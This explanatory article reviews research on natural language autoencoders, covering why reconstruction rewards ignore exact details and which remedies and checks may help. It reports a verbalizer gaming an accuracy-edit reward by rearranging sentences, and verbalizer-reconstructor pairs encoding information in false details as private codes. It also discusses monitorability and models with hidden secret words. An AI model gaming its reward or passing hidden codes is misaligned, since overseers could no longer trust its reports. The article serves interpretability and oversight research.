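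A trained reconstructor wouldn't take the digit at face value if the verbalizer often got it wrong. To see what it would do instead, suppose that the ten digits correspond to ten equidistant vectors, so that there are no near misses. The verbalizer gives the right digit with probability q and picks each of the nine wrong ones equally often. Let v be the vector for the digit it writes, measured from the mean of all ten. The ten vectors add up to zero, so the other nine add up to −v, and the average of the true vector is

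q · v − (1 − q)/9 · v = (10q − 1)/9 · v

This average is the reconstruction with the smallest expected squared error. The reconstructor should therefore move only a fraction (10q − 1)/9 of the way towards the stated digit, which leaves an error of

p · (1 − ((10q − 1)/9)²)

If the verbalizer chooses digits at random, q is 0.1, the fraction is 0 and the error is p. Random digits therefore add no error compared with leaving the digits out, because the reconstructor ignores them. A verbalizer that is right half the time still leaves 80% of the error. One that is right 24% of the time, the reported rate for details in Claude Opus 4.6's explanations, leaves 98%.

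This can leave training stuck. Within a single step, the reconstructor is fixed, and the advantage of a right digit over a wrong one is proportional to the same fraction, (10q − 1)/9. With random digits, the advantage is zero. The reconstructor gains nothing by using random digits, and while it ignores them, training doesn't push the verbalizer towards the right ones. A verbalizer that starts slightly above chance can improve, but at q = 0.2 the advantage is only a ninth of what it would be with a perfectly reliable verbalizer, and could easily be lost among the larger differences made by the rest of the explanation. Meanwhile, the verbalizer learned to include dates and quotations during the warm start, and the KL penalty discourages changes to that behaviour.

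Lek and colleagues prove a more general limit. For activations of length 1, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can reach with an explanation z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the mean of all the activations that lead the verbalizer to write z. Information that leaves this mean where it was can't raise the reward, however useful it would be to a person. On the circle of digits, the statement "the digit is 2 or 7" rules out eight of the ten possibilities, but 2 and 7 are opposite each other, so their mean is the centre and the statement earns no more than silence. The statement "the digit is 1 or 2" would remove about 90% of the error. A verbalizer that has narrowed a digit down to two candidates therefore gets credit for saying so only if the candidates are close together.

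### An NLA that tries to quote

One digit may account for very little of the variance, but the many details in a passage could together account for much of it. One researcher trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. After supervised training, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when given the true 64 tokens, but only 0.19 when given the verbalizer's attempt to quote them. An ordinary NLA reached 0.35 at the same stage.

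Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to 0.67, the same as for the ordinary NLA, but the quotations were still mostly wrong. In one test passage, a web development company warned a public television network that another developer was scamming it, but the NLA wrote about someone searching for a web developer among unreliable vendors. For a passage from Aristophanes about what cities learn from their enemies, it produced a lecture on friendship in a similarly old-fashioned tone. Both outputs ended with the right word, and the second with the right phrase ("it will be better for").

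The FVE of 0.81 shows that correct wording, taken as a whole, improves reconstruction a lot. Accurate quotation would have given the verbalizer a far higher reward at the start of reinforcement learning, so low variance can't be the only reason it didn't quote accurately. But the high FVE doesn't mean that the 64 tokens can be extracted from the activation. The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the target model, so it can repeat most of the original computation when given the true text, even if no decoder could recover the text from the resulting vector. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the words were absent from the activation or present but unreadable to the verbalizer.

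Reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.19 to 0.67 without correct wording, closing about three-quarters of the gap to 0.81. The remaining 0.14 is a rough estimate of what perfect quotation could still have added, but the reconstructor also changed during training, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The researcher calls this a quick experiment and doesn't have much confidence in the results.

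### Starting from false summaries

The warm start on deliberately false summaries, mentioned earlier, tests more directly whether a high FVE requires true claims. The researchers gave this NLA the same reinforcement learning as a control NLA that had started from ordinary summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims that both NLAs made about 1,000 new texts:

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
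|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor on Claude's summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |

One NLA ended up making ten times as many plausible claims as the other, but its FVE was only 0.02 higher. The FVE values alone would give no reason to suspect that the explanations differed so much.

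The verbalizer also learned the false summaries almost as easily as the ordinary ones, with a final loss of 1.43 compared with 1.39. The researchers found this surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps the verbalizer couldn't predict most of the details in the ordinary summaries either, so it made little difference when Claude replaced them with false ones. The 21% figure is consistent with this, since it shows that most claims were already wrong before reinforcement learning began.

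The researchers suggest two ways almost entirely false explanations could support a good reconstruction. The few true parts may be enough, since even the false summaries usually quoted the last words correctly, and the paragraph about those words matters most to the reconstruction. Alternatively, the falsehoods may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood for recipes and another for contracts, the reconstructor can learn to infer the kind of text from the kind of falsehood. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require falsifying the last words too.

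Reinforcement learning can remove useless text quickly. In another version of the experiment, the researchers added the same sentence, a call for the destruction of Carthage, to every summary. The sentence disappeared from all explanations within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. When they instead worked admiring metaphors about Carthage into the summaries, the share of explanations mentioning the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

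Training removed a sentence about Carthage that was harmless to the reconstruction but took up space in an explanation of limited length. If invented names were equally useless, we would expect training to remove them too, so their survival is hard to explain by harmlessness alone. They may survive because they carry some information, or because it is easier to drop one fixed sentence than to stop naming people and places in a description that otherwise calls for them.

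### Swapping, deleting and flipping claims

Researchers can measure what a detail contributes by editing the explanation and running it through the same reconstructor again. Three such tests seem to give contradictory results.

The blog post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* (2026) reports a swap test on an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B. About 90% of this NLA's specific claims had no support in the text. The researcher replaced all names, numbers and quotations in 400 explanations with others of the same category, and the FVE fell by an average of 0.219. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. On Anthropic's public NLAs, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103. The researcher concludes that the reconstructor relies mainly on the specifics, even though most of them are false.

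Training this NLA more than doubled its FVE, from 0.185 to 0.413, but judges preferred the later explanations only 54.5% of the time, which is close to chance. When the researcher then added a reward for specifics that occur in the source, the share of correct specifics more than tripled while the FVE hardly changed. This is some of the best evidence that the verbalizer can give more true details than it does under the ordinary reward, although it may partly have learned to choose safer details.

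However, the swaps changed more than exact content. The most extreme example replaced "Bing Maps" with a Stripe payment product and "Redmond, WA" with Austin, and the FVE fell by 0.89. Since "Bing Maps" indicates that the text is about online maps, this swap also changed the topic. The opposite rewrite turned a "technical geospatial context" into a "financial accounting scenario" but kept "Bing Maps", which still indicated the right subject, and it lowered the FVE by only 0.003. The test shows that names matter to the reconstruction, but it doesn't show that their exact spelling matters.

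Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both differences held on average but were noisy for individual texts. They may also depend more on what the claims are about than on whether they are true. True claims are more often about the theme, and the explanation's last paragraph, which contributes most to the reconstruction, usually names the current token correctly. A fairer test would compare true and false claims of the same kind, such as a right and a wrong surname.

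*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested much smaller changes. Dingeto had a language model replace one claim at a time with a false alternative and leave the rest of the explanation as it was. The score is the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original activation after subtracting the average activation from both, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2% lowered the score by more than 0.02 when replaced, 2.1% lowered it by more than 0.05, and 1.6% by more than 0.10.

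The size of the edits strongly affects how many claims seem to matter. The first language model Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time, mostly because it rewrote nearby text along with the claim. This made about seven times as many claims seem to matter. The model he used for the final results made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

The swap and flip results are compatible if each detail contributes a little. Suppose an explanation contains 20 specifics and each adds 0.01 to the score. No single flip would reach even the lowest threshold, but swapping all 20 would lower the score by about 0.2, close to the drop in the swap test. In the idealised calculation with equidistant digits, flipping a digit that accounts for 1% of the variance would lower Dingeto's score by only about 0.01, even if the reconstructor relied on it completely. Dingeto also describes his 2% as a lower bound,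 because when the activation was known to contain a topic, a control test recovered it only 28% of the time.

According to Dingeto, this NLA misses specifics largely because the activation doesn't contain them. Linear probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the gist of the text, and accuracy on specifics was about the same from layer 16 to layer 27. But linear probes can miss information that other decoders find, as the experiments on digits showed. For 316 false claims whose true value was a single token, Dingeto also looked for that token with the logit lens. It was among the top 50 in 0.6% of cases at the NLA's layer and in 10.1% at layer 27. So some of the missing details become visible near the output, perhaps because the model is about to write them, but most don't.

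### False details as a code

Dingeto found clearer evidence of false cues in an artificial setting. He trained small language models on stories built from a template, each with a character, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He took the activation after the first three details but before the last two, so he knew exactly which details it could contain. He then trained an NLA in the usual way.

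One story has Mia in a forest with a compass. The NLA described her at a market with a mirror, and added that she goes on to paint. This explanation scored 0.94 on reconstruction. Changing "market" to another place lowered the score by 0.10, and changing "mirror" to another object lowered it by 0.11. Changing "Mia", the only one of these details that was true, lowered it by just 0.01. Changing "paint" lowered it the most, by 0.14. The model hadn't yet reached the character's activity when Dingeto took the activation, so "paint" can't have described anything in the story so far. The reconstructor had learned to use the word as a signal for something else.

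Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To test whether they were private to each pair of models, Dingeto scored the same explanations with a second reconstructor that had never trained on that verbalizer's output. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the coded details affected the score, but with the second, only 8% to 23% did. True details that mattered to the first reconstructor still mattered to the second, so the second being weaker doesn't fully explain the drop.

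The same experiments show that a verbalizer can miss details that are present in the activations. In stories about a marketplace, probes recovered some details 55% to 72% of the time, while the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary NLAs. The artificial stories have five slots and at most 20 words per slot, so two models can easily settle on a code, but natural text has no such slots. Most claims made by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B are also false, so if it relied heavily on individual false words, the flip test should have found that more than a few percent of its claims matter. The test could still miss a weaker code spread over many words.

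Other tests for hidden codes change an explanation's wording or order but leave its false details in place, so they can't detect a code that consists of false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar result for an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Rewording by an outside model moved the reconstruction by a median of 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation, and shuffling the word order moved it by 15.2%. These results make a code based on particular wording unlikely. But an accurate paraphrase or French translation of "Mia carries a mirror" still mentions the mirror, even if that detail is false.

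### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this weakness is part of the reconstruction test itself. The test checks whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and a wrong description can still do that, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. FVE compares vectors, so it can't distinguish a claim that only helps identify the activation from one that describes it accurately. Šekrst and Geld focus mainly on claims about what a model believes or intends, which are hard to check. Names and numbers are easier to check because readers can compare them with the source text.

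*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* used 40 conversations to test whether reconstruction can distinguish the right explanation from a wrong one, or from one with a single wrong detail. The reconstructor turned each of two explanations into a vector, and the test checked which vector was closer to the true activation. The right explanation gave the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with an explanation of another conversation. It did so only 60.2% of the time against a copy of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so this result could be chance. A human reader would have a harder task, since nobody outside the test can compare the reconstruction with the true activation.

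The original reconstruction was typically about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one token moved it by 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error, so it ended up hardly any further from the target. On average, changing one claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while using an explanation of a different conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as a changed claim. The verbalizer's phrasing would therefore affect reinforcement learning much more than whether one of its claims is right.

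The 60.2% is hard to interpret, though, because the study deliberately treats the NLA's original explanation as the true one, as there is no independent record of what is true of an activation. When Lek and colleagues checked the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, more than 90% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would be expected to produce a result near chance. The study would test exact content better if it started from explanations that people had corrected against the source and then changed one correct name or number in each.

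### Do errors increase during training?

If the reward favoured false details, they should become more common during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for their Claude models, and they take this as evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage false claims. They would have expected the rate to fall, because deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones.

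The error rate rose in studies of smaller open models. In the control NLA of the warm-start experiment, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues repeated Anthropic's training recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and found that errors increased along with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90.

These correlations overstate the disagreement. Lek and colleagues calculated them for an index that gives equal weight to the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted and the number of writing defects per explanation, each relative to its level after the warm start. Explanations averaged fewer than one writing defect at the start and had 0.7 to 1.0 more later in training. The share of these claims was already high and rose by at most 11 percentage points. Most of the rise in the index therefore comes from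 worse writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily.

The remaining difference between a flat rate and an increase of around ten points could come from the size of the target models, the judges or the warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for Anthropic's models, while Lek and colleagues used a smaller Qwen model. Their explanations also became more specific as they became less accurate. In the test with pairs of similar texts, the gap between the matching and the other explanation grew from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 on a logarithmic scale. Most of this growth came from the other text's explanation, which increasingly led the judge to the wrong answer and so cannot have fitted both texts equally well.

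A shift towards specific claims could raise the overall error rate without making the NLA worse at anything. Suppose the rates reported for Opus 4.6 held throughout training, with the text supporting 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details. If half of the claims are about themes at the start and a quarter at the end, the share of supported claims falls from 44% to 34%. The published training curves don't separate themes from details, so it isn't clear whether NLAs get worse at names and numbers during training or just mention more of them.

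## Ways to get exact content right

Because reconstruction barely distinguishes 1519 from 1520, the most direct remedy is to add a second reward that does.

### Rewarding details that match the source

The researcher who ran the swap test on an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B also changed the verbalizer's reward to combine the usual reconstruction reward with a match score. A program picks out the names, numbers and similar details in an explanation, and the match score is the share of them that it finds in the text that produced the activation. If an explanation mentions Jake and 17 but the text mentions only Jake, the score is 0.5.

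On texts that the NLA had not seen in training, the results were:

| Further training steps | Match score | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

Language-model judges preferred the new explanations 83.6% of the time. The score rose about as much in the second 400 steps as in the first, so longer training might have raised it further. But after 800 steps, more than half of the details still had no match in the text, and the researcher tried the method on only one model.

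The verbalizer isn't given the text, so any matching detail must come from the activation or from a guess. The reward also favors safe guesses, because it measures the share of the explanation's details that are right, not the share of the text's details that the explanation includes. An explanation of the Korean passage that gives only the name "Joseon" would score 1, while one with three correct names and a wrong date would score 0.75, although it tells the reader more. Searching for the explanation's details in a different text on the same subject would show how many matches come from guessing.

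A more serious problem is that the reward counts only what is in the source text as correct. If a model has worked out that a sum is 491 but hasn't written it yet, an explanation that mentions 491 loses reward. Training would then discourage exact content that can't be copied from the source text, which is what people most need an NLA for, since anyone with the text can already look up its names and dates.

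Bazzani and Mossing partly avoid this problem by using Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. It reads the text before the activation and four sampled continuations of up to 40 tokens, then scores each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9. An explanation can therefore get credit for a number that the model being explained is about to write. But if that model is about to write a wrong answer, an explanation that gives the correct one may still count as false.

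With s as the judge's score, they add

0.0213 · (s − 5) / 4

to the reconstruction reward. They chose the constant so that this term accounts for about half of the variance in the total reward. After 500 ordinary training steps, 50 steps with the judge substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. The NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations, but its other abilities didn't clearly suffer.

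When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague instead. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The supervised one gave no names and described an academic event in a "likely university setting". After the short phase, the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. In that phase, the judge was instructed to give almost no credit for vague statements, which may have helped.

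A reward for accuracy seems to need some outside source of truth. Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction when edited. The reward went up, but a separate check showed no increase in such claims. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences in ways that raised the reward.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse outputs. Its method, AVPO, aims to reduce missing information and invented details. AVPO improved results on activations from two models and on six kinds of text.

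Penalizing length might also discourage invented details. One researcher reduced the reward slightly for each token in the explanations of Qwen3-8B's activations. A penalty of 0.002 per token shortened the explanations by about 40% and lowered the FVE by only 0.015. Some of the reduction in length came from terser wording, and the researcher didn't measure whether false claims became less common. Under the heaviest penalty, the explanations usually contained only a few words from the end of the text. These words may well be exact, but they are also the easiest to find without an NLA.

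### Rewarding information that the mean leaves out

Flow-NLA, a method by Lek and colleagues, changes the reconstruction test itself. An ordinary reconstructor has to answer with a single vector, u. Averaged over all the activations that lead the verbalizer to write an explanation z, its squared error is

2 − 2 μ(z) · u

Here μ(z) is again the mean of those activations. The best u points in the same direction as μ(z) and leaves the error of 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖ given earlier, so both depend on the set of possible activations only through its mean.

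Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the explanation is "horizontal". This rules out up and down, but the mean of left and right is (0, 0), the same as the mean of all four. The smallest possible average error is 2 with or without the explanation, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

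In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation:

noisy copy = a · h + b · ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of the activation remains visible. The reconstructor has to use the explanation to help remove the noise. In the example, suppose b is 0.6 times a and the noisy copy, divided by a, is (0.55, 0.5). This point is almost as close to up as to right.

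Without the explanation, the probabilities are about 51% for right, 44% for up and 5% for the other two together. The best estimate is the average of the four directions weighted by these probabilities, (0.48, 0.41), which has a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out up and down, which raises the probability of right to about 95%. The best estimate is then (0.91, 0), with a squared error of 0.008. The explanation makes the noisy copy much easier to interpret, even though it doesn't change the mean of the possible activations.

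The full reward adds up the noise-removal errors over a wide range of noise levels. Almost clean copies reveal the activation without any explanation. Copies that are nearly all noise bring back the original problem, because the best estimate then depends only on the mean. Most of the reward therefore comes from the levels in between. With ideal reconstructors, the average reward for "horizontal" is about log 2, or 0.69 nats. This is one bit, the information needed to halve the number of possibilities.

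The same reasoning applies to digits. With ten equally likely digits, the statement "the digit is 2 or 7" carries log 5, or 1.61 nats, of information, though it earned nothing under squared error. A fully correct digit carries log 10, or 2.30 nats. In the ideal case, these values don't depend on whether the digit accounts for 1% of the activation's variance or 0.1%, as long as some noise levels hide it and others reveal it. Flow-NLA could therefore address both the small-variance and partial-answer problems.

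It wouldn't help a verbalizer that writes digits at random, because the reconstructor would still learn to ignore them. A correct digit would also have to compete for reward with the rest of the explanation, much of which may be worth more than 2.30 nats.

Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with their own ordinary NLAs for the same models:

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA | True continuation chosen, ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA |
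|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

The share of false or unsupported claims fell by 9 to 17 percentage points, with little change in how well the explanations identified the continuation. Most claims in the Flow-NLA explanations still lacked support. Lek and colleagues point out that the new reward still favors any wording that helps predict the activation, even if that wording is false.

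Flow-NLA's improvement may come from making fewer unsupported guesses rather than from conveying more exact content. On questions that separate two similar texts, such as who lent the book to whom, its matching explanations were about as helpful as those from ordinary NLAs. If the new reward brought out many more specific facts, scores on these questions should have improved. The study has no separate score for digits or names, so the argument about digits remains theoretical.

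### Changing the target model

If an activation doesn't hold a detail, no reward for the verbalizer can recover it. Dingeto therefore trains the target model to keep certain details readable. His method, RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to one layer during training. Each classifier predicts a chosen fact about the text from the activation, and the model's loss becomes

loss = language-modeling loss + w · classifier loss

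The weight w controls the tradeoff between predicting text well and keeping these facts easy to extract. After training, Dingeto discards the classifiers and tests the activations with newly trained probes, because the model and the original classifiers could have adapted to each other.

In his artificial stories, the new probes recovered all the chosen details, and the language-modeling loss rose by only 0.001 nats per token. NLAs trained on these models produced these details correctly almost every time, without the private codes that had appeared in all the standard runs.

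Dingeto then continued the training of Pythia-160M, a small language model that had already learned from ordinary text. The classifiers had to tell whether certain words had occurred recently. In the next table, the probe score measures how well a probe ranks words that occurred above words that didn't, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect:

| Chosen words | Probe score | Rise in language-modeling loss |
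|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77–0.80 | – |
| 64 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 nats |
| 512 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 nats |

The rise for 64 words is small enough to be due to chance. For 512 words, the rise means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 13% to 18% lower on average (geometric mean). Part of the difference between the two rows may come from the weight w, which was ten times larger in the 512-word run.

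The classifiers can also reach a low loss without making anything readable. In an earlier run with 512 words, they did this by always predicting that a word was absent, which is nearly always correct for rare words. New probes showed that the training had achieved nothing. Giving equal weight to present and absent words fixed the problem.

The benefit only partly carried over to the explanations. For the changed Pythia model, 44% of the context words the verbalizer stated were correct, compared with 6% for the unchanged model. The verbalizer mentioned 29% of the words it could have found, compared with 7%. But when Dingeto set a probe to find the same share of words, about 80% of the ones it reported were correct. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for true statements closed this gap. The probe is therefore the better choice for checking whether a particular word was present.

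The probe can also check the verbalizer. On the changed model, it flagged 93% of the false claims about chosen words, and 87% of its flags were correct. Dingeto also tested it by replacing a true word in an explanation with the false one that gave the best reconstruction score. The probe still separated false claims from true ones on the changed model, with a score of 0.95, but scored 0.51, which is chance, on the unchanged one.

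RECAP protects only what its designers list in advance. For words outside the list, the probe was no better on the changed model than on the unchanged one (0.66 compared with 0.70). This severely limits its use for names, because nobody can list every surname a model might read. Numbers could be more suitable, since ten classes for each of four digit places would cover every year from 1000 to 9999, but Dingeto didn't try this.

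The method also requires training the target model, so it can't help with a model that nobody is willing to retrain. If fine-tuning continues without the extra classifiers, the chosen details become harder to read within a few hundred steps. A model can also store a detail for the classifier without using that detail itself. When Dingeto altered the activations at the trained layer, the model's behavior barely changed.

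### More layers and more positions

Giving the verbalizer more activations is less intrusive than changing the target model. Bazzani and Mossing trained an ordinary NLA for Qwen3-8B using only activations from layer 24. On six models with secret words, it named the word more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer.

Bazzani and Mossing therefore built a version that receives the activations from layers 8 to 35 at one position, or 28 vectors. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. This version was better at finding secret words in the early layers and about as good or better on the other tests. It might also help with exact wording, which is often easiest to recover from middle layers, but they report no separate result for this.

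To include earlier positions, they added one more vector, a weighted average of the activations at all previous tokens:

z(t) = Σ wₛ · V h(s), summed over positions s before t

V is a learned matrix, and the weights wₛ are larger for positions whose activations point in a similar direction to the current one after another learned transformation. The extra vector helped the NLA identify the era of a book excerpt but made little difference elsewhere. An average over hundreds of tokens seems likely to capture style well but a single digit poorly.

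Bazzani and Mossing saw a much larger effect on wording when they gave the verbalizer twelve neighboring activations separately. Its explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. This is likely because the current token at each position is the easiest to recover, so the verbalizer can read one token from each activation instead of extracting a long quotation from a single one.

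This would be valuable to someone who had the activations but not the text. For anyone else, the NLA's explanation may be taken up by words they can already see. Quotation also earns much of the reward. A reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens and no explanation reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA. The twelve-position version was no better than the ordinary NLA at finding secret words, and it was worse early in training.

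Averaging neighboring activations lets one explanation cover many tokens, so long transcripts take less work to read. But the NLAs named secret words less often as the averages covered more positions. The secret word shows up mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, and averaging dilutes it. Signs that the model had made up a fact, however, became easier to find, until the average covered more than the made-up passage. For a number that appears at one position, it is better to explain each activation separately.

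In all these versions, the reward still comes from rebuilding layer 24 at one position. If an earlier layer holds a digit that doesn't help rebuild layer 24, the verbalizer gets no reward for mentioning it. Bazzani and Mossing also tried having the reconstructor rebuild several layers, but found no clear benefit.

### Running generated text through the original model

A MAEM's text, unlike an NLA's explanation, can be checked by running it directly through the original model. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues generated 64 texts per activation, the best one had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for a single text.

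These are close matches for vectors with thousands of numbers, but they can't establish a digit.

Suppose again that a digit accounts for 1% of the variance. A text that reproduced everything else perfectly but contained a random digit would still reach a cosine of 0.99 on average. A score of 0.87 leaves far more than 1% of the variance unexplained, so the text could contain the right digit, a wrong digit or no digit.

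Comparing two nearly identical texts would be more informative. A researcher could take the best MAEM text, write one version with 1519 and another with 1520, and see which gives the higher cosine. Most other errors are the same in both versions and should largely cancel out. The result would still depend on the surrounding text, so she would want the same year to give the higher cosine in many different texts.

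Agreement among a MAEM's texts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tend to resemble each other. By one measure of diversity, a set of eight was equivalent to 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for passages from a corpus search. If all eight mention the same year, they may all come from the same guess.

The forward-pass check also works better for what a model has read than for what it has computed. An activation just before an answer may represent 491 as the result of a calculation. When a generated text contains "491", the activation at that number represents it as the current token, possibly in a different form. The two vectors could then differ even if the MAEM had found the right number.

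### Reading existing explanations

Most people who use NLAs will have to work with existing ones. If they have the source text, they can check any claim about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to a specific claim when it recurs at several tokens.

They tested the second rule by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how often each claim from the final explanation had appeared at the earlier positions. Recurring claims were more likely to be true.

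Explanations from neighboring positions aren't independent evidence, though, because their activations come from almost the same text and the same verbalizer generated them all. If the verbalizer associates Joseon with a particular king, it may name him at every position. For numbers, it also helps to count the alternatives. If 1519 appears in six explanations and no other year appears in any, that is much better evidence for 1519 than if the explanations give six different years, including 1519.

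A simple control is to change the detail in the source text. For example, a researcher can replace 1519 with 1523, run the target model again and use the NLA to explain the activations at the same positions. The year in the explanation should change to 1523 if the verbalizer read it from the activation, and stay the same if the verbalizer guessed it from the topic. This test needs only the target model and the NLA, and it also works for names.

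The choice of position matters at least as much. For a number in the text, the best position is usually its last token, since earlier tokens can't contain the digits that follow. For a number the model has computed, the best position is just before it writes the answer, when the answer isn't in the text yet. An explanation at a later comma or line break is more likely to describe the passage in general. Secret words are an exception, because they often appear at the markers that open a turn.

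### Confirming a suspected number

When the exact value matters, researchers can take a candidate number from an explanation and test it with other methods. In the rigged-tool case, Opus had worked out 491, according to the explanation. Components for "ends in 91" supported this but gave no evidence about the hundreds digit. A researcher with full access to a model could test all three digits.

Suppose Llama-3.3-70B has just read "327+164=" and hasn't answered yet. Its public NLA reads layer 53, and several explanations of the activation at the equals sign mention 491. That number isn't in the prompt, but the verbalizer could have found 327 and 164 in the activation and added them itself. The researcher therefore trains three probes instead of relying on the NLA. The probes use activations from the same layer and position, and each predicts one digit of the correct sum.

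She trains the probes on several thousand other additions, leaving out every sum that equals 491 or 492 so that the probes can't memorize those answers. She also trains probes on an early layer. If those do just as well, the probes may be doing the addition themselves.

Suppose each probe is right 90% of the time on new sums, and the three probes now give 4, 9 and 1. If their errors are independent, all three will be right for about 73% of sums. The numbers 491 and 492 differ only in the last digit. If the last-digit probe's errors are spread evenly over the nine other digits, it is 81 times as likely to give 1 when the digit is 1 as when it is 2. If its errors are split evenly between the two neighboring digits, the ratio is 18. She should therefore check which errors the probe makes before relying on it.

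The probes can show that the activation contains 491, but not that the model uses it. For this she needs activation patching. She takes the activation at the equals sign from "326+166=", whose answer is 492, and inserts it at the same place in the original problem. She chose these numbers so that different explanations predict different answers:

| The model writes | What the inserted activation probably supplied |
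|---|---|
| 490 | Only the first number, 326 |
| 491 | Nothing that affects the answer |
| 492 | The sum, or both numbers |
| 493 | Only the second number, 166 |

One pair of problems could be misleading, so she repeats this with a few hundred pairs built the same way. If the model usually writes the equivalent of 492, the inserted activation controls the answer. To test whether the activation supplies the sum or both numbers, she can edit only the part that the last-digit probe reads, changing the 1 to a 2. If the model then writes 492, it is using the sum's last digit. A failed edit would be weaker evidence, because models may store a number in several ways.

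If the model still writes 491 after the full patch, she should try later layers before concluding that it doesn't use the stored sum. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same kind of patch had almost no effect at layer 20 but fully changed the answer by layer 24. Likewise, 491 might be readable at layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B even if the model's answer isn't determined until a few layers later.
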